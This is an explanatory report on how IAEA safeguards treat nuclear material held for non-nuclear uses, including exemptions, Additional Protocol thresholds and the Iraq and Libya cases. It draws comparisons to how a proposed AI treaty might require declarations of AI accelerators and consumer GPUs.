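# Declaring exempted nuclear material and AI accelerators held for non-AI purposes

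## Why uses outside a treaty's purpose raise a declaration problem

Nuclear safeguards are the system of accounting, reporting and inspection through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Some of that material is used in industries unrelated to nuclear energy. The IAEA's guide for states on providing information (IAEA, 2016) mentions thorium in fluorescent bulbs and magnesium alloys, uranium in coloured glass, and depleted uranium in the shielded containers that carry radioactive sources. A state with the right plants could still turn a glassworks' uranium into weapons material. Safeguards agreements therefore had to specify what a state must tell the IAEA about material held for non-nuclear purposes.

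An agreement to limit AI development would face the same difficulty with chips. Large AI models need many specialised processors, so processors are a natural thing to count. But gamers, film studios, cryptocurrency miners and research laboratories also own processors, many of which can train AI models. No such AI treaty is in force, so the comparison here is with proposals. In both fields, an item held for a harmless purpose could serve the restricted one, and its owner can change the purpose without moving the item.

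### Correct and complete declarations

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept safeguards on all "source material" (natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) and "special fissionable material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) in their peaceful nuclear activities. These safeguards protect against diversion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion for these states as removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors need not find a bomb, or a plan for one, to establish diversion if a state cannot say where its material went.

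A declaration is correct if everything the state has declared is present, in the declared amount and use, and complete if the state has left out nothing it had to declare. Suppose a state lists 100 drums of uranium and inspectors count 100 drums. The declaration is correct, but another drum in an unlisted shed would make it incomplete. Recounting the listed drums would not reveal the extra one, so to check completeness, inspectors have to search for items whose location they have not been given.

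Lawful uses outside the treaty's purpose mainly affect whether inspectors can verify that a state's declaration is complete. If glassworks don't have to report their uranium, an inspector who finds uranium in an unlisted warehouse learns very little, since the warehouse may belong to a glassmaker. If they do have to report it, the same find is a discrepancy that the state must explain.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) started from an IAEA framework and divided the task the same way for AI. Inspectors would have to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could run on spare capacity in a known data center, or on chips that are in a hidden one or scattered over many sites. A state that wanted to cheat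 would pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so an exemption that opens one easy route weakens the whole arrangement, however closely inspectors watch the others.

### Four states of nuclear material

Safeguards law recognises four conditions of material, not just "nuclear" and "other", and a batch of uranium can pass through all four.

| State of the material | What puts it there | What the state still owes the IAEA |
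|---|---|---|
| Not yet at the starting point of safeguards | Its composition and purity do not yet suit fuel fabrication or enrichment | No full accounting; reports on certain imports and exports and, under the Additional Protocol, on larger holdings |
| Under safeguards | It has reached that purity and left the plant or process stage that produced it, or has entered the country in that condition | Full accounting, regular reports, inspection |
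| Exempted | The IAEA has granted the state's request, because the quantity is small or the use is non-nuclear | Reduced reporting; the national authority must go on accounting for it |
| Terminated | The IAEA has found it consumed, diluted past any relevant nuclear use, or practicably irrecoverable | Usually nothing, apart from information on certain wastes |

Exemption differs from termination in that exempted material can still be recovered. A lamp manufacturer's stock of thorium can qualify for exemption because the factory will put it to a non-nuclear use, but someone could still take it out of storage and irradiate it in a reactor. Once the thorium is inside finished bulbs, the IAEA treats it as practicably irrecoverable and can terminate safeguards on it. Material that is only inconvenient to recover for the time being is classed as retained waste and stays under safeguards.

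Exemption is also designed to be reversible. Before a state exports exempted material, or processes or stores it with safeguarded material, it must generally bring the exempted material back under safeguards. Material declared for a harmless purpose is therefore treated more lightly while that purpose lasts, but it is released from safeguards only if the material itself changes. Most of the hardware in the later sections has a harmless purpose, but very little of it undergoes a change like that from thorium powder to light bulb.

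After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared weapons programme, IAEA members agreed the Additional Protocol, based on the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). The protocol requires a state to also report larger holdings of source material that has not reached the starting point, much of its exempted material, and its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of nuclear equipment. Inspectors gained complementary access, a right to visit such locations selectively, but they may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

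The Protocol also changed how the IAEA treats omissions. If a state with a Protocol in force fails to list nuclear material as the Protocol requires, the IAEA counts that material as "undeclared nuclear material." Failing to report exempted uranium therefore turns an otherwise permitted holding into the kind of material inspectors are looking for.

### Chips, and how to count them

Computing hardware varies in how well it suits the restricted use. An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for matrix arithmetic, which means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Training a neural network consists mostly of this arithmetic. Manufacturers usually sell accelerators for data centers, with large, fast memory and connections for linking many together. A consumer GPU is a graphics processor sold for personal computers. It can also run AI software, because drawing a scene in a game also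 takes many simple calculations at once, but it generally has less memory and slower links to other GPUs.

No software can make a mining ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) train a neural network, because its circuits perform a single calculation, such as the hash function that Bitcoin miners repeat trillions of times.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total FLOP in a training run measures how much calculation the run took, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip calculates. An agreement could limit the size of a training run in FLOP or the hardware a party holds in FLOP/s. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the numbers, because most accelerators work much faster on 16-bit numbers than on the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation. It also matters whether the rate is "dense",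 meaning that it excludes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a higher rate that includes them.

An agreement needs a common unit to add up different kinds of chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is its computing rate divided by that of one Nvidia H100, an AI accelerator that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. A chip rated at 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the same basis counts as 0.2 H100-equivalents.

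Take 16 H100s, a number that returns later as a limit in one draft treaty. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run achieves only a fraction of the rated speed, called utilization. At 50% utilization:

- 16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take those 16 chips about 40 years. Developers shorten the time by spreading the work over thousands of chips, which then have to exchange results. Usually, each chip processes a share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change, and the system combines these changes before the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 140 gigabytes. A data-center link of 400 gigabits per second transfers that in about three seconds,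 while a home connection of one gigabit per second takes nearly 19 minutes, and a run has many thousands of steps. The largest models also don't fit in the memory of any single chip, so even one step requires several chips to exchange data.

A thousand consumer GPUs in a thousand bedrooms are therefore much less useful for a large training run than their total in H100-equivalents suggests. How much less is uncertain, since developers can design runs that exchange data less often. Baker and colleagues define a large-scale cluster cautiously, counting chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

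Safeguards have long used a comparable unit, the effective kilogram. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the mass is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts as 0.81. Ten tonnes of natural uranium or twenty of thorium also count as one. The formula gives much less weight to material that needs much further work before it could be used in a weapon. The H100-equivalent, by contrast, measures only speed, so a networked accelerator in a data center counts the same as equal computing power scattered across gaming computers.

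### Three possible answers, and what decides between them

When an item is held for a use outside the treaty's purpose, the drafters can require the holder to declare it anyway, exempt it because of its use, or set a declaration threshold, a quantity below which nobody has to report. A threshold gives owners a reason to divide a large holding into small ones. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which requires a report if the small holdings together exceed a limit.

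These answers can be combined. Exempted nuclear material is not subject to full accounting, but under the Additional Protocol a state must still report much of it, some only above a threshold. So for any proposed exemption, it matters exactly which duty it removes. Four questions help decide what a given case needs, and the first is how much is held.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. Chips have no agreed equivalent. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, but acknowledge that dangerous uses of an advanced model may not need that scale. At equal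 utilization, 16 H100s do about as much computation in a year as 2,000 do in three days. They also do not tie their definition to today's chips, because a future consumer product may match present industrial hardware. A limit fixed in FLOP/s will therefore cover more and more ordinary computers, whereas ten tonnes of uranium will be as useful to a weapon-maker in twenty years as it is now.

The second question is how fast the holder could convert the item. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, and three to twelve months for natural or low-enriched uranium and for thorium. These figures deliberately assume the worst case, in which every plant the state would need already exists and works. By the same standard, an operator could convert an accelerator from climate simulations to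 AI about as fast as they could load different software. Gaming cards would take longer because somebody would have to collect them, house them and wire them together, and mining ASICs cannot be converted at all.

Conversions also differ in how easily they can be detected. Natural uranium has to pass through an enrichment plant or a reactor before it can be used in a weapon, which gives inspectors another place to look and traces to sample, but a chip that switches from rendering to training stays in its rack. Baker and colleagues point out that finding a data center is far from enough to establish what it is used for. They propose activity records made by the chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and power meters, but think the technical methods could be circumvented until much more research is done. Where conversion is quick and hard to detect, a declaration of purpose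 gives little assurance by itself, so the case for declaring the hardware is stronger.

Declaring such uses also has drawbacks, however. The preamble to the IAEA's model text refers to the duty to avoid hampering economic development and to protect commercial secrets, and several of the text's reporting duties expressly do not require detailed accounting. Baker and colleagues expect that checking small-scale computing would mean intruding on consumer hardware, and warn that verification in general can expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

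The nuclear negotiators faced this pressure too. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) concludes that states found common ground only by reducing the burden on industry. The IAEA had once proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, with verification. The final text requires routine reports only of exports, and nobody verifies them systematically. Neither of its two equipment lists contains any dual-use items, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. This is an awkward precedent for AI because the Protocol brought uranium and thorium in non-nuclear use into the declarations but left out machines that serve both purposes, and most of the chips in question are dual-use machines.

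## Uranium concentrate declared before full safeguards begin

Uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, is the powder that a mill extracts from mined ore. Most of it becomes reactor fuel, though makers of glass and ceramics have also used uranium. Ordinary concentrate is not pure enough for full safeguards to apply. Before the Additional Protocol, a state could produce and store any amount of it at home without telling the IAEA, as Iraq did for its weapons programme. The Protocol's rule on concentrate, Article 2.a.(vi), closes this gap.

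### Iraq's imported and home-made concentrate

Iraq bought large quantities of concentrate from Niger and Portugal. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it declared these properly and did not misuse them. It also produced more than 100 tons of its own at Al Qaim and sent it to a secret conversion plant at Al Jesira. Conversion plants purify concentrate and turn it into the compounds that later stages need. Al Jesira was equipped to make uranium dioxide and uranium tetrachloride. The tetrachloride is the feed for electromagnetic separation, one of the methods Iraq was using to try to enrich uranium for weapons. In this method, magnets bend beams of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter uranium-235 lands apart from the rest.

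Concentrate is commonly 60% to 85% uranium by weight. At those grades, 100 tonnes contains 60 to 85 tonnes of uranium, or 6 to 8.5 significant quantities.

Iraq's safeguards agreement followed the IAEA's standard model, INFCIRC/153. Under that model, a state had to report concentrate that it imported or exported, unless the trade was for specifically non-nuclear purposes. It did not have to report concentrate that stayed in the country where it was made until the material was pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Iraq's reports therefore included the shipments from Niger and Portugal, but the IAEA heard nothing about Al Qaim's location or the concentrate it produced.

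Iraq broke its agreement later, when Al Jesira's product was pure enough that full accounting should have begun and Iraq concealed it instead. The IAEA had little chance of noticing, because it knew of neither the plant nor the stock that supplied it. It could have requested a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones. But Rosenthal and colleagues report that such requests had come to seem confrontational, and that the Director General would have needed a compelling case to put to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Evidence of a lawful, unreported mill would probably not have been enough. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA had "no effective way to detect or investigate" the diversion of this uranium. Iraq also exploited a smaller gap by using exempted material for laboratory research.

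The drafters of the standard model deliberately left concentrate out of full accounting. Starting at a later stage kept the system affordable and focused inspectors on the most significant material. Rosenthal and colleagues think some limits of this kind were essential in 1970. But a stock of raw uranium matters more when more states can process it, and they add that the technical case for the limits weakened as enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and easier to obtain.

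### What a state must now report

Article 2.a.(vi) applies to source material that has not yet reached the point where full safeguards begin. It covers holdings, exports and imports separately, with the same limits for each: ten tonnes of uranium and twenty of thorium. These limits apply to the weight of the element alone, so a store of uranium concentrate weighs somewhat more than ten tonnes when it reaches the limit.

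| Provision | When a report is due | What the state reports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Holdings | More than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium at one location; also smaller stores of more than 1 tonne each, if together they exceed the same limits | Quantity, chemical composition, use or intended use |
| (b) Exports for specifically non-nuclear purposes | One export above the limit, or smaller exports to the same state that together exceed it within a year | Quantity, chemical composition, destination |
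| (c) Imports for specifically non-nuclear purposes | One import above the limit, or smaller imports that together exceed it within a year | Quantity, chemical composition, current location, use or intended use |

A state must give the use of any holdings it reports, but the use doesn't affect whether it must report them. The IAEA text covers material "whether in nuclear or non-nuclear use". A ceramics company with 12 tonnes of uranium in its warehouse is therefore in the same position as a fuel company with 12 tonnes, and neither could avoid a report by describing its plans differently. The IAEA can learn that the stock exists without first establishing what the owner intends to do with it.

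The rules for trade differ because provisions (b) and (c) cover only the non-nuclear uses that the older agreement leaves out. The older agreement sets no minimum quantity, so a state that imports nine tonnes of uranium in concentrate for a reactor programme must report the shipment. If the state imports the same amount for glassmaking, the older agreement doesn't require a report, and the shipment is below the Protocol's ten-tonne limit. A state can therefore keep a modest shipment out of the trade reports by misstating its purpose, although the uranium may still appear among the state's holdings if it has other stores.

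A country also totals its yearly exports separately for each destination state, but totals its imports together whatever their origin. A country that sells nine tonnes of uranium to each of three others for ceramics reports none of the sales, while a country that buys four tonnes from each of three suppliers must report all 12 tonnes.

The information on holdings "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy". Under full safeguards, an operator records material in identified batches, takes stock periodically and compares the result with the amount expected from its records. The IAEA's secretariat explained the lighter duty for concentrate in an outline that it sent to the Board with its 1996 draft of the Protocol, and that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce. States would not have to make new measurements, take physical inventories or close a material balance, and they could estimate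 any quantity that nobody had measured. A state that declares 12 tonnes one year and 11.7 the next therefore does not have to produce records that account for the missing 300 kilograms, although it would for purified uranium.

This concession had both a legal and a practical purpose. The outline argued that the new duties did not move the starting point of safeguards because they fell far short of full accounting. States could tell the IAEA about their concentrate without accepting routine inspection of every mine and warehouse.

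The state also no longer has to provide information about material for non-nuclear use once it is in its non-nuclear end-use form, such as a finished glaze. The ceramics company's powder counts towards the limit while it is in the warehouse, but the company doesn't have to add up the uranium in the tiles it has sold. The IAEA therefore has an incomplete account of the stock. If the company's holding falls from 12 tonnes to three, the state doesn't routinely have to show that the other nine went into tiles. The IAEA can ask for an explanation if it notices the change, because the Protocol entitles it to request clarification of anything in a declaration.

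Article 2.a.(v) requires a state to report the location, operating status and estimated capacity of each mine and each plant that makes concentrate, together with production for the country as a whole. The IAEA can also request the current figure for a single mine or plant. It can then compare production with the state's declared exports, deliveries to fuel plants and growth in stocks. If a country's mines produce 500 tonnes of uranium in a year and those three add up to only 400, the 100-tonne gap may have an innocent explanation, but the IAEA has a specific discrepancy to ask the government about.

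If these rules had applied to Iraq, it would have had to declare both Al Qaim's production and any stock above the limit. It might well have lied, as it did about Al Jesira. But failing to report the concentrate would have been an immediate breach, and anyone who discovered the plant could have shown that Iraq's declaration was incomplete.

### Adding up smaller stores

To illustrate the aggregation rule for holdings, suppose that a state has uranium concentrate at four sites, containing 12, 6, 5 and 0.8 tonnes of uranium. It has no thorium.

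- The site with 12 tonnes exceeds the limit by itself, so the state declares it by location.
- The sites with 6 and 5 tonnes are each below ten tonnes but above one. Together they hold 11, so the state declares a national aggregate of 11 tonnes.
- The site with 0.8 tonnes is below the one-tonne floor. The state does not declare it or include it in the aggregate.

The IAEA learns of 23 tonnes out of 23.8. If the five-tonne site then uses 1.5 tonnes, the two middle sites hold only 9.5 tonnes between them, and both drop out of the declaration. The state's declared uranium falls from 23 tonnes to 12, though it has used only 1.5. The 12-tonne site does not count toward the aggregate, which includes only the "other locations".

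A state can thus keep up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, exactly one significant quantity, in stores of more than one tonne each without reporting them. There is no cap on the total held in stores at or below the one-tonne floor, so a state could in principle divide 100 tonnes among 100 sites and declare nothing. It would have to run 100 stores, move material between them, and collect everything again for conversion, risking discovery at each step. The floor makes sense if the IAEA thinks dispersal on that scale is unlikely or conspicuous, and it spares universities and small workshops from reporting a few drums.

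The aggregation rule makes the state report more of its uranium, but a national total helps inspectors less than a declaration by location. The Protocol gives inspectors access to any location the state has identified under Article 2.a.(vi), normally with at least 24 hours' notice. There they may count items, take samples and measurements, and examine records of the material's quantity, origin and destination. A national total of 11 tonnes does not identify any location. On the Protocol's text alone, inspectors would have to ask the government where the material was, or use their separate right to take environmental samples at a location they specify, which has narrower conditions.

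### Where the limits came from

The secretariat's 1996 draft already contained the ten- and twenty-tonne limits. The secretariat took them from paragraph 37 of the standard safeguards agreement, which sets the amounts of purified material that a state may have exempted as small quantities. The outline accompanying the draft does not derive the figures independently. Borrowing them has some consistency, since it would be odd to require reports on amounts of raw concentrate small enough to qualify for exemption even after purification.

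The outline sought a balance in the declarations as a whole, leaving no relevant information off limits while sparing states "excessive or irrelevant requests". It argued that reports on concentrate would give a more complete picture of the uranium and thorium a state could use, and let the IAEA check whether the state's holdings were consistent with its declared nuclear programme. On mines, it pointed out that states already gave the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency the same kinds of information for a regular survey of uranium supply. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, gave a similar account in the letter that opens *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which asked the President to send the American version of the Protocol to the Senate. He wrote that the Protocol's overall design reflected states' interest in balancing effectiveness against interference with legitimate activities.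 He also thought that broad declarations would make the early stages of a weapons programme substantially harder to hide.

The final text of 1997 was stricter than the draft in some respects and easier in others. The draft applied its limit to each location and each shipment separately, so a state with ten stores of nine tonnes each could have kept all 90 tonnes out of its declaration. The final text added the one-tonne floor and the national aggregate, so the same state must report all 90. It also added the yearly totals for successive exports and imports. The negotiators eased the rule by extending the cut-off at end-use form, which the draft had applied only to exempted material, to concentrate as well, and by moving the annual deadline from 31 March to 15 May.

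Ten tonnes is a high limit if the aim is to catch every quantity of uranium that could supply a bomb. A state has to report only when the amount at one location or the aggregate exceeds a full significant quantity, and a cautious designer would set the threshold lower. The limit is easier to defend because the IAEA has other declarations and inspections directed at the plants and reactors that would have to process the uranium next. The reports on concentrate also serve mainly as a basis for comparison, and they can do that without including every drum. Both defences depend on the later stages being hard to hide. If a state could easily hide a small enrichment plant, an unreported ten tonnes would be a more serious omission.

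States with nuclear weapons have adapted the rule for a different purpose. The UK government (2024) published a protocol under which Britain reports exports of such material to states without nuclear weapons. It uses the same ten-tonne limit and the same yearly total for successive exports to one country. The corresponding article does not require Britain to report its holdings. Britain may lawfully have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA would learn little about proliferation from its stock, but reports of its exports help the agency check what other states have declared.

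### How old the information can be

A state first declares its holdings within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, then sends an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. Reports on non-nuclear imports and exports are due on the same date each year. If a new stock of 12 tonnes arrives on 1 January 2026, the update covering it is due on 15 May 2027, so the IAEA may not learn of the stock for over 16 months. If the stock arrives on 31 December 2026, the wait is at most four and a half months.

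States may report sooner, and the IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) encourages them to, partly to keep declarations from all arriving in mid-May. Under the same guidelines, an annual update is valid as of the last day of its period, so the year-end figure may omit a domestic stock that a company builds up in February and uses by November. The IAEA also rounds quantities to the nearest tenth of a reporting unit. If the unit is the tonne, as the 1996 outline proposed for concentrate, changes of a few tens of kilograms can go unrecorded.

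A delay of 16 months exceeds the IAEA's estimated conversion time of three to twelve months for natural uranium, so in the worst case a state could turn a new stock into a weapon before the declaration was due. The annual report cannot give timely warning of a fast programme, and the negotiators evidently didn't intend it to. They wanted more recent information on exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, so they required quarterly reports on those exports, due within 60 days of the quarter's end.

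An annual report is better for establishing how much uranium a country has and where most of it is kept, since neither usually changes quickly, than for finding out what an owner is doing with it this month. This would be even more true of chips, because a yearly register of large holdings could stay reasonably accurate, while a yearly statement of what the chips were running could be out of date the next day.

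### The missing drums in Libya

Libya was a test of how such declarations work when a government has lost control of some of its territory. In March 2023, the IAEA told its member states that ten drums of uranium concentrate, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, had gone missing from a Libyan site outside the government's control. Within days, forces based in eastern Libya said they had found the drums nearby.

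The missing 2.5 tonnes was a quarter of a significant quantity. If those drums had held the only concentrate in Libya, Article 2.a.(vi) would not have required a report on them, because the amount was above the floor but well below ten tonnes. Inspectors discovered that the drums were missing because Libya had declared the material at that location and they went there to check. A rounded national total, updated once a year, would have been a poor way to discover the loss.

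The case also shows how much the arrangement depends on the government knowing what is in its warehouses. Libya's government was responsible for declaring material across the whole country, including in a store it could not guard, and it could not have been expected to correct its figures promptly when the drums disappeared. The agency's selective right of access was more useful here than the reporting threshold, but inspectors could use it only because someone had already told them which site to visit.

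## Nuclear material exempted from safeguards

Uranium pure enough for reactor fuel comes under full safeguards even if its owner wants it for crane counterweights. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt such material under the conditions in INFCIRC/153, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Iraq used exempted material in secret research, and the Additional Protocol now requires states to declare much of their exempted material.

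### Exemption by use and by quantity

Under paragraph 36(b) of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA exempts material that a state uses in non-nuclear activities, such as making alloys or ceramics, if the material can still be recovered. Under paragraph 37, it exempts small quantities whatever their use. Only the state, not the material's owner, can request an exemption, and the IAEA "shall" grant it if the material meets the conditions.

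Paragraph 36 also contains two narrower exemptions. One covers gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium in the sensing parts of instruments. The other covers plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope whose high heat output makes it useful for powering spacecraft but very poor material for a weapon.

Whether a use counts as nuclear depends on which property of the material the user needs. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013), written for the more than 100 countries with little or no nuclear material, classes reactor fuel and radioactive sources as nuclear uses because they depend on the behaviour of the atomic nucleus. A depleted-uranium shield in a hospital is a non-nuclear use, even though it blocks radiation, because it relies on the metal's density. Thorium in an aircraft alloy is also a non-nuclear use,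 because it is added for mechanical strength. A similar test would not separate gaming chips from AI chips, because rendering and training both rely on a graphics card's ability to do many calculations at once.

The model agreement sets no maximum for exemption by use, so a state could in principle have 500 tonnes of uranium exempted for counterweights. American rules are stricter. *§ 75.26 Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, lists the same three kinds of material as paragraph 36, including material in non-nuclear use, but requires exempted amounts to stay within the quantity limits of the American safeguards agreement.

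Exemption by quantity has a cap for each country as a whole:

| Material | How the state counts it | Most that it can have exempted at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight | 1 kg, shared with the next two rows |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | Weight × enrichment | Shares the same 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20% | Weight × 5 × enrichment² | Shares the same 1 kg |
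| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium with more than 0.5% uranium-235 | Weight | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium with 0.5% uranium-235 or less | Weight | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Weight | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA's Board of Governors can raise these amounts, but only for all states alike.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, a common level for power-reactor fuel. With the enrichment written as a fraction, it counts as:

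- 100 × 5 × 0.04² = 0.8 kg

The exemption would use 0.8 kg of the country's 1 kg limit. The remaining 0.2 kg would cover another 25 kg of the same uranium or 200 grams of plutonium. At 8% enrichment, the original 100 kg would count as 3.2 kg, because doubling the enrichment quadruples the count, and the IAEA could not exempt it all. From 20% upwards, the count is the weight of uranium-235. The two formulas give the same answer at 20%, so a state gains nothing by keeping its enrichment just above or just below that level.

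The 2013 guide describes the limit as one effective kilogram, but this is only a rough equivalent. Paragraph 37 allows a state to have 125 kg of uranium enriched to 4% exempted. The formula for effective kilograms lacks paragraph 37's factor of five, so it would allow 625 kg.

The caps for the most dangerous materials are well below the amount needed for a bomb. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, and 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% is about a twenty-fifth. The caps for natural uranium and thorium, which a state would still have to enrich or irradiate, each equal a full significant quantity.

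### Recoverable and practicably irrecoverable material

Under paragraph 13, a state that wants to use safeguarded uranium for ceramics must agree with the IAEA on when safeguards may end. Under paragraph 35, they can end only if both consider the uranium practicably irrecoverable. If it is still recoverable, the state can only have it exempted, like the lamp factory's thorium before it goes into bulbs.

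Under the general rule in paragraph 11, safeguards end when material has been consumed or diluted, or is practically irrecoverable. If the material is in residues that are merely uneconomic for the state to process for now, the state and the IAEA must consult under paragraph 35 on which safeguards measures should continue.

The IAEA's 2016 guide treats the uranium in coloured glass as practicably irrecoverable. A competent chemist could extract uranium from a green glass bowl, but each bowl contains very little and the bowls are in thousands of homes. If the glass were 2% uranium by weight, obtaining ten tonnes of uranium would require collecting and dissolving 500 tonnes of glassware. The same reasoning applies to ceramic glazes and gas lantern mantles, because a tile has only a thin coating of uranium and a mantle only a little thorium.

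Nuclear material in its non-nuclear end-use form can still be easy to recover. A depleted-uranium shield is a finished product, but it is also a solid block of metal that a foundry could melt. If the IAEA exempted the shield for its use, the Additional Protocol does not require the state to declare it, even though safeguards on the metal have not terminated. The shield's legal position is closer than a glass bowl's to that of a gaming card, because a card in use can also be put to another purpose.

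A state may still have duties after safeguards on its material have terminated. The IAEA's model Protocol requires a state to give 180 days' notice before further processing certain radioactive waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, even though safeguards on the waste have terminated. No such notice is required when a laboratory puts its small exempted quantity to a new use, and the IAEA may learn of the change only from the next annual update.

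### Bringing exempted material back

The rule that exempted material must return to safeguards before it is added to safeguarded stock comes from paragraph 38. It prevents owners from using exempted material to hide a loss. Suppose a warehouse has 500 kg of safeguarded uranium, someone adds 100 kg of exempted uranium, and inspectors later find 590 kg. The owner could say that the missing 10 kg came from the exempted portion, for which the IAEA receives no detailed accounts. If the state first brings the 100 kg back under safeguards, the books show 600 kg and the owner has to explain the loss.

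The procedure is called de-exemption, and under the 2016 guide a state should complete it before transferring material to waste as well as before exporting it. A state must de-exempt material on the same basis as the original exemption. If the IAEA exempted uranium because of its use, the state cannot de-exempt it as a small quantity. Separate records for the two kinds of exemption let the IAEA see how much of the paragraph 37 allowance a state has used.

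The state must also re-enter the material in its accounts at its original weight. If a company obtained an exemption for 250 kg and now finds only 247 kg, the national authority first records the return of 250 kg, then records the missing 3 kg as material unaccounted for and adds an explanatory note. The accounts therefore show any loss that occurred during the exemption, though perhaps only years after it happened.

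### Exempted material in Iraq's secret research

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Their routine access covered agreed points in its three declared facilities, which were two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how Iraq used other buildings on the site to separate plutonium from uranium it had secretly irradiated. Iraq also converted uranium oxide there into metal and into compounds used for enrichment, and operated equipment for electromagnetic separation.

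Iraq used material exempted under paragraph 37 to support small-scale research for this programme at Tuwaitha. Rosenthal and colleagues do not say how much exempted material Iraq used or in which experiments. Exemption by quantity, unlike exemption by use, allows nuclear work, so the material's presence in a nuclear laboratory was not suspicious in itself. INFCIRC/153 also gave the IAEA no information about exempted material and no access to it. Iraq could have moved the material into a building that inspectors never entered without the move appearing in any report to the IAEA.

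The caps in paragraph 37 rest on the assumption that a small amount of material poses a small risk. This is reasonable if the worry is that a state will build the exempted material into a bomb. It is much less reasonable for research, because chemists can learn to make a uranium compound or separate plutonium with far less material than a weapon needs, and then apply the method to a larger hidden stock. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from Iraq and other cases that research with even small quantities can be an important sign of undeclared activities. The IAEA therefore has reason to ask what a laboratory might be learning from a few grams of plutonium.

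A threshold for chips could have a similar gap. If researchers can develop a prohibited training method on a few processors, a rule that counts only large clusters would not cover the work until someone scaled it up.

### What the Additional Protocol requires

Article 2.a.(vii) of the Additional Protocol treats the two kinds of exemption very differently. For material exempted by quantity, a state must declare the quantities, uses and locations, and there is no minimum. For material exempted by use, it must declare the quantities and uses at each location only if three conditions hold:

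- The IAEA exempted the material under paragraph 36(b).
- The material is not yet in its non-nuclear end-use form.
- The amount exceeds the paragraph 37 caps.

Even then, estimates are enough, as they are for concentrate.

The IAEA's 2004 guidelines illustrate this with a declaration from an invented country, Ruritania. A casting company there has 12.5 tonnes of depleted uranium for making radiation shields. The metal contains 0.6% uranium-235 and is therefore subject to the ten-tonne cap, so Ruritania declares it. If it contained 0.3%, the cap would be 20 tonnes and the company would not appear in the declaration. The company would also be left out if it cast enough of the metal into finished shields to bring the remainder below ten tonnes.

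Ruritania also declares 10 grams of plutonium and 60 grams of uranium enriched to 2% at a laboratory that examines used fuel, and 35 grams of uranium enriched to 40% at a university engineering school. Together these count as:

- 10 + (60 × 5 × 0.02²) + (35 × 0.4) ≈ 24 grams

This is about 2.4% of the national allowance, yet the declaration gives each laboratory's address and its use of the material. The university is making experimental fuel. Given Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, it makes sense to be stricter with a few grams in a nuclear laboratory than with several tonnes in a foundry.

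The IAEA can check declarations of small quantities against its own records. The 2016 guide says the declared amounts should be directly comparable with those the state reported when it obtained the exemptions. If Ruritania has had 24 grams exempted and declares only 15, the IAEA can ask about the other nine. A state doesn't have to send an accounting report when exempted material moves from one domestic laboratory to another, but it must track the move and update the location in its declaration.

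No such comparison is possible for exemption by use. As with the ceramics company's concentrate, the declared stock falls whenever a factory turns material into products, and the state does not routinely have to show where the material went.

The IAEA's two guides also differ on how to apply the threshold. The 2004 guidelines require a declaration if the amount at one location exceeds it, while the 2016 guide refers to the total. Suppose three foundries in a state each have eight tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.6%, all exempted by use and awaiting casting. The state would declare nothing under the 2004 guidelines but all 24 tonnes under the 2016 guide.

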